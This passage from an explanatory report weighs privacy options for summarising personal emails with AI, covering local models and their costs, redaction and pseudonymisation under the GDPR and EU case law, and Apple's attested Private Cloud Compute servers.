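That fits on a laptop with 32 GB of memory and leaves some room for the emails. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 GB. So although companies publish the weights of some very capable models, most people can run only much smaller ones at home.

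The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models' benchmark scores within about a year. That estimate is more than a year old, and hosted models have improved quickly since then, so even a lag of a few months can matter for difficult work. Benchmark scores may also overstate small models' abilities, because developers can tune the models for the tests.

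The gap matters less for Ana's summary than for a long task with many steps. Summarising 40 short emails is fairly easy for a good small model, but she should check that all of them were processed. Some programs save memory by limiting how much text the model can process at once. A 4,000-token limit would cover only a quarter of the 16,000 tokens of email, and the summary might give no sign that anything was missing.

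In the forum thread *Privacy concerns using an LLM with Assist?*, one user of the home automation program Home Assistant roughly estimated that a computer for running local models would cost $500 to $1,500 upfront. The same user typically spent $20 a month on a paid cloud model. At those prices, the computer would take 25 to 75 months to pay for itself, not counting electricity. The estimate appears to date from late 2025, and hardware prices have changed since.

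Ana's use is much lighter. At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, sending 80,000 tokens costs 24 cents. If she sent that much every day, she would take more than 11 years to spend $1,000. If her current laptop can run a suitable model, switching to local use would cost her almost nothing. If she had to buy new hardware, she would be paying mainly for privacy.

### Redacting prompts on the laptop

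If a user needs a better model than the laptop can run, the assistant can replace identifying details before sending the text to a hosted model. For example, it changes "Marta" to "Person 3", keeps a list of the replacements on the laptop, and puts the name back when the answer arrives. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymisation, because someone with the list can still connect the text to a person. Data is anonymous only if nobody can realistically make that connection.

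In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether coded data is still personal data when the recipient doesn't have the list matching codes to people. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of winding up Spain's Banco Popular in 2017. It invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, but the General Court annulled the EDPS's decision.

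The Court of Justice overturned the General Court's judgment on 4 September 2025. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025), a press release, gives three main findings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who wrote it, because it expresses that person's thinking.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in all cases. If a recipient really cannot identify the people concerned, it may not be personal data for that recipient.
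- The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte. For this duty, what counts is whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments, not whether Deloitte could do so later.

The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but the GDPR has the same definition of personal data. So if the bookkeeper is the controller and sends a coded ledger to a model provider, she must still tell her clients' customers about the provider, because she has the names even though the provider doesn't.

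The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, adopted in July 2026, leave the provider little scope to rely on the judgment to avoid the GDPR. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), whether data is personal for a processor depends on the controller's perspective. If the provider is the bookkeeper's processor, the coded ledger remains personal data for both of them. She still needs a contract with the provider and, if it is in the United States, a legal route for the transfer.

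A recipient that uses the data for its own purposes may be in a different position. An analysis on eh.at gives the example of a hospital that sends coded patient data to an independent research institute. If the institute has no realistic way to identify the patients, the data may be anonymous for the institute while remaining personal data for the hospital. A model provider that is a controller for abuse monitoring could make the same argument. Its case would be weaker, because it also has the customer's account details and earlier prompts, and any of those prompts might contain a name that the redaction missed.

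The draft guidelines presume that data is anonymous if nobody can single out one person's record, link it to another dataset or draw meaningful inferences about an individual from it. Marta's email would probably fail this test even with her name removed, because it describes one person's treatment and another email in the same batch might mention who drove "Person 3" to the clinic. A provider's contractual promise not to identify anyone helps, but Stephenson Harwood notes that the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

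The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments kept the existing definition but added an amendment on pseudonymisation.

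The details of that amendment could greatly affect redaction. Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that an early September draft would have treated pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. If the final law included such a rule, some providers could argue that redacted prompts were outside the GDPR, but the bookkeeper could not, because she would still have the list. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February 2027.

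How well redaction protects people depends on what the software misses. In *De-identification of patient notes with recurrent neural networks*, Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues (2017) tested a program that found 97.4% of the identifying details in a standard set of hospital notes. Newer tools may do better, but personal emails in Spanish are less uniform than English hospital notes.

If each of Ana's 40 emails contained five such details, a program with that success rate would miss about five of the 200. Assuming that the misses were independent, it would clean any one email completely about 88% of the time:

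0.974⁵ ≈ 0.88

About 35 emails would go out with every identifying detail removed, and five would still contain at least one. A single missed surname could reveal who "Person 3" is in all the other emails.

Even with every name removed, the remaining content can reveal personal details. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models Reddit comments and asked them to infer the writers' attributes, such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and common anonymisation tools did little to prevent this. Redaction is useful for account numbers and names in a ledger, but it helps Marta much less, because the sensitive part of her text is what she wrote about herself, which is also what Ana wants summarised.

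### Hosted models in protected hardware

Instead of hiding details from the model, a company can run the model on servers that its own staff cannot look into. Apple introduced the best-known system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests that are too large for an iPhone or Mac. Google and Meta have since announced similar ones. In Apple's system, a request goes through these steps:

1. Apple publishes the software that its servers run and records each version in a public log that it cannot secretly alter.
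2. Before sending anything, the user's device asks a server for cryptographic proof that it is running one of the listed versions. This proof is called attestation.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed the check can read it. Apple's other equipment along the way cannot. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address.
4. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request. Its software has no remote login through which staff could read the text, and no general-purpose logs that might store it.

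This is a much stronger safeguard than a promise not to look at prompts. To keep prompts, Apple would have to install different software on its servers. Users' devices would refuse to send requests to those servers unless Apple published the new software, and outside researchers could then find the change.

The company hosting the model is still a recipient in law, even if no employee reads the text, because the GDPR's definition of processing includes fully automated operations. If a company that only stores encrypted files is a processor, then a company whose servers decrypt a prompt and run a model on it is at least a processor. The bookkeeper would have the same disclosure, contract and transfer duties as with any other hosted model.

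A company acting as an independent controller could try citing the *SRB* judgment to argue that it has no realistic means of identifying anyone in text it cannot see. The argument has some force, since the design blocks the obvious means. But the company designs the hardware and writes the software, so a regulator could reasonably ask whether it could later change them to gain access. Under the EDPB's draft view, the argument is irrelevant for a processor.

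Protected hardware does more to limit what courts and governments can get, because the server doesn't keep the prompt after answering. To comply with an order to preserve future conversations, like the one against OpenAI, the company would have to redesign the system rather than just turn off scheduled deletion. The bookkeeper can therefore make a much stronger case in her transfer assessment than she could with an ordinary hosted model.

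The protection depends on the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server chips. Someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack did not target Apple's servers. Few people have physical access to a data centre's servers, but the company that runs it does, and protected servers are supposed to spare users from having to trust that company.

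Ana's assistant must also perform the attestation check itself. If it relies on a router to send the emails to protected servers, the router can read them first. The attestation covers only the server that runs the model, not any web search the assistant makes afterwards.
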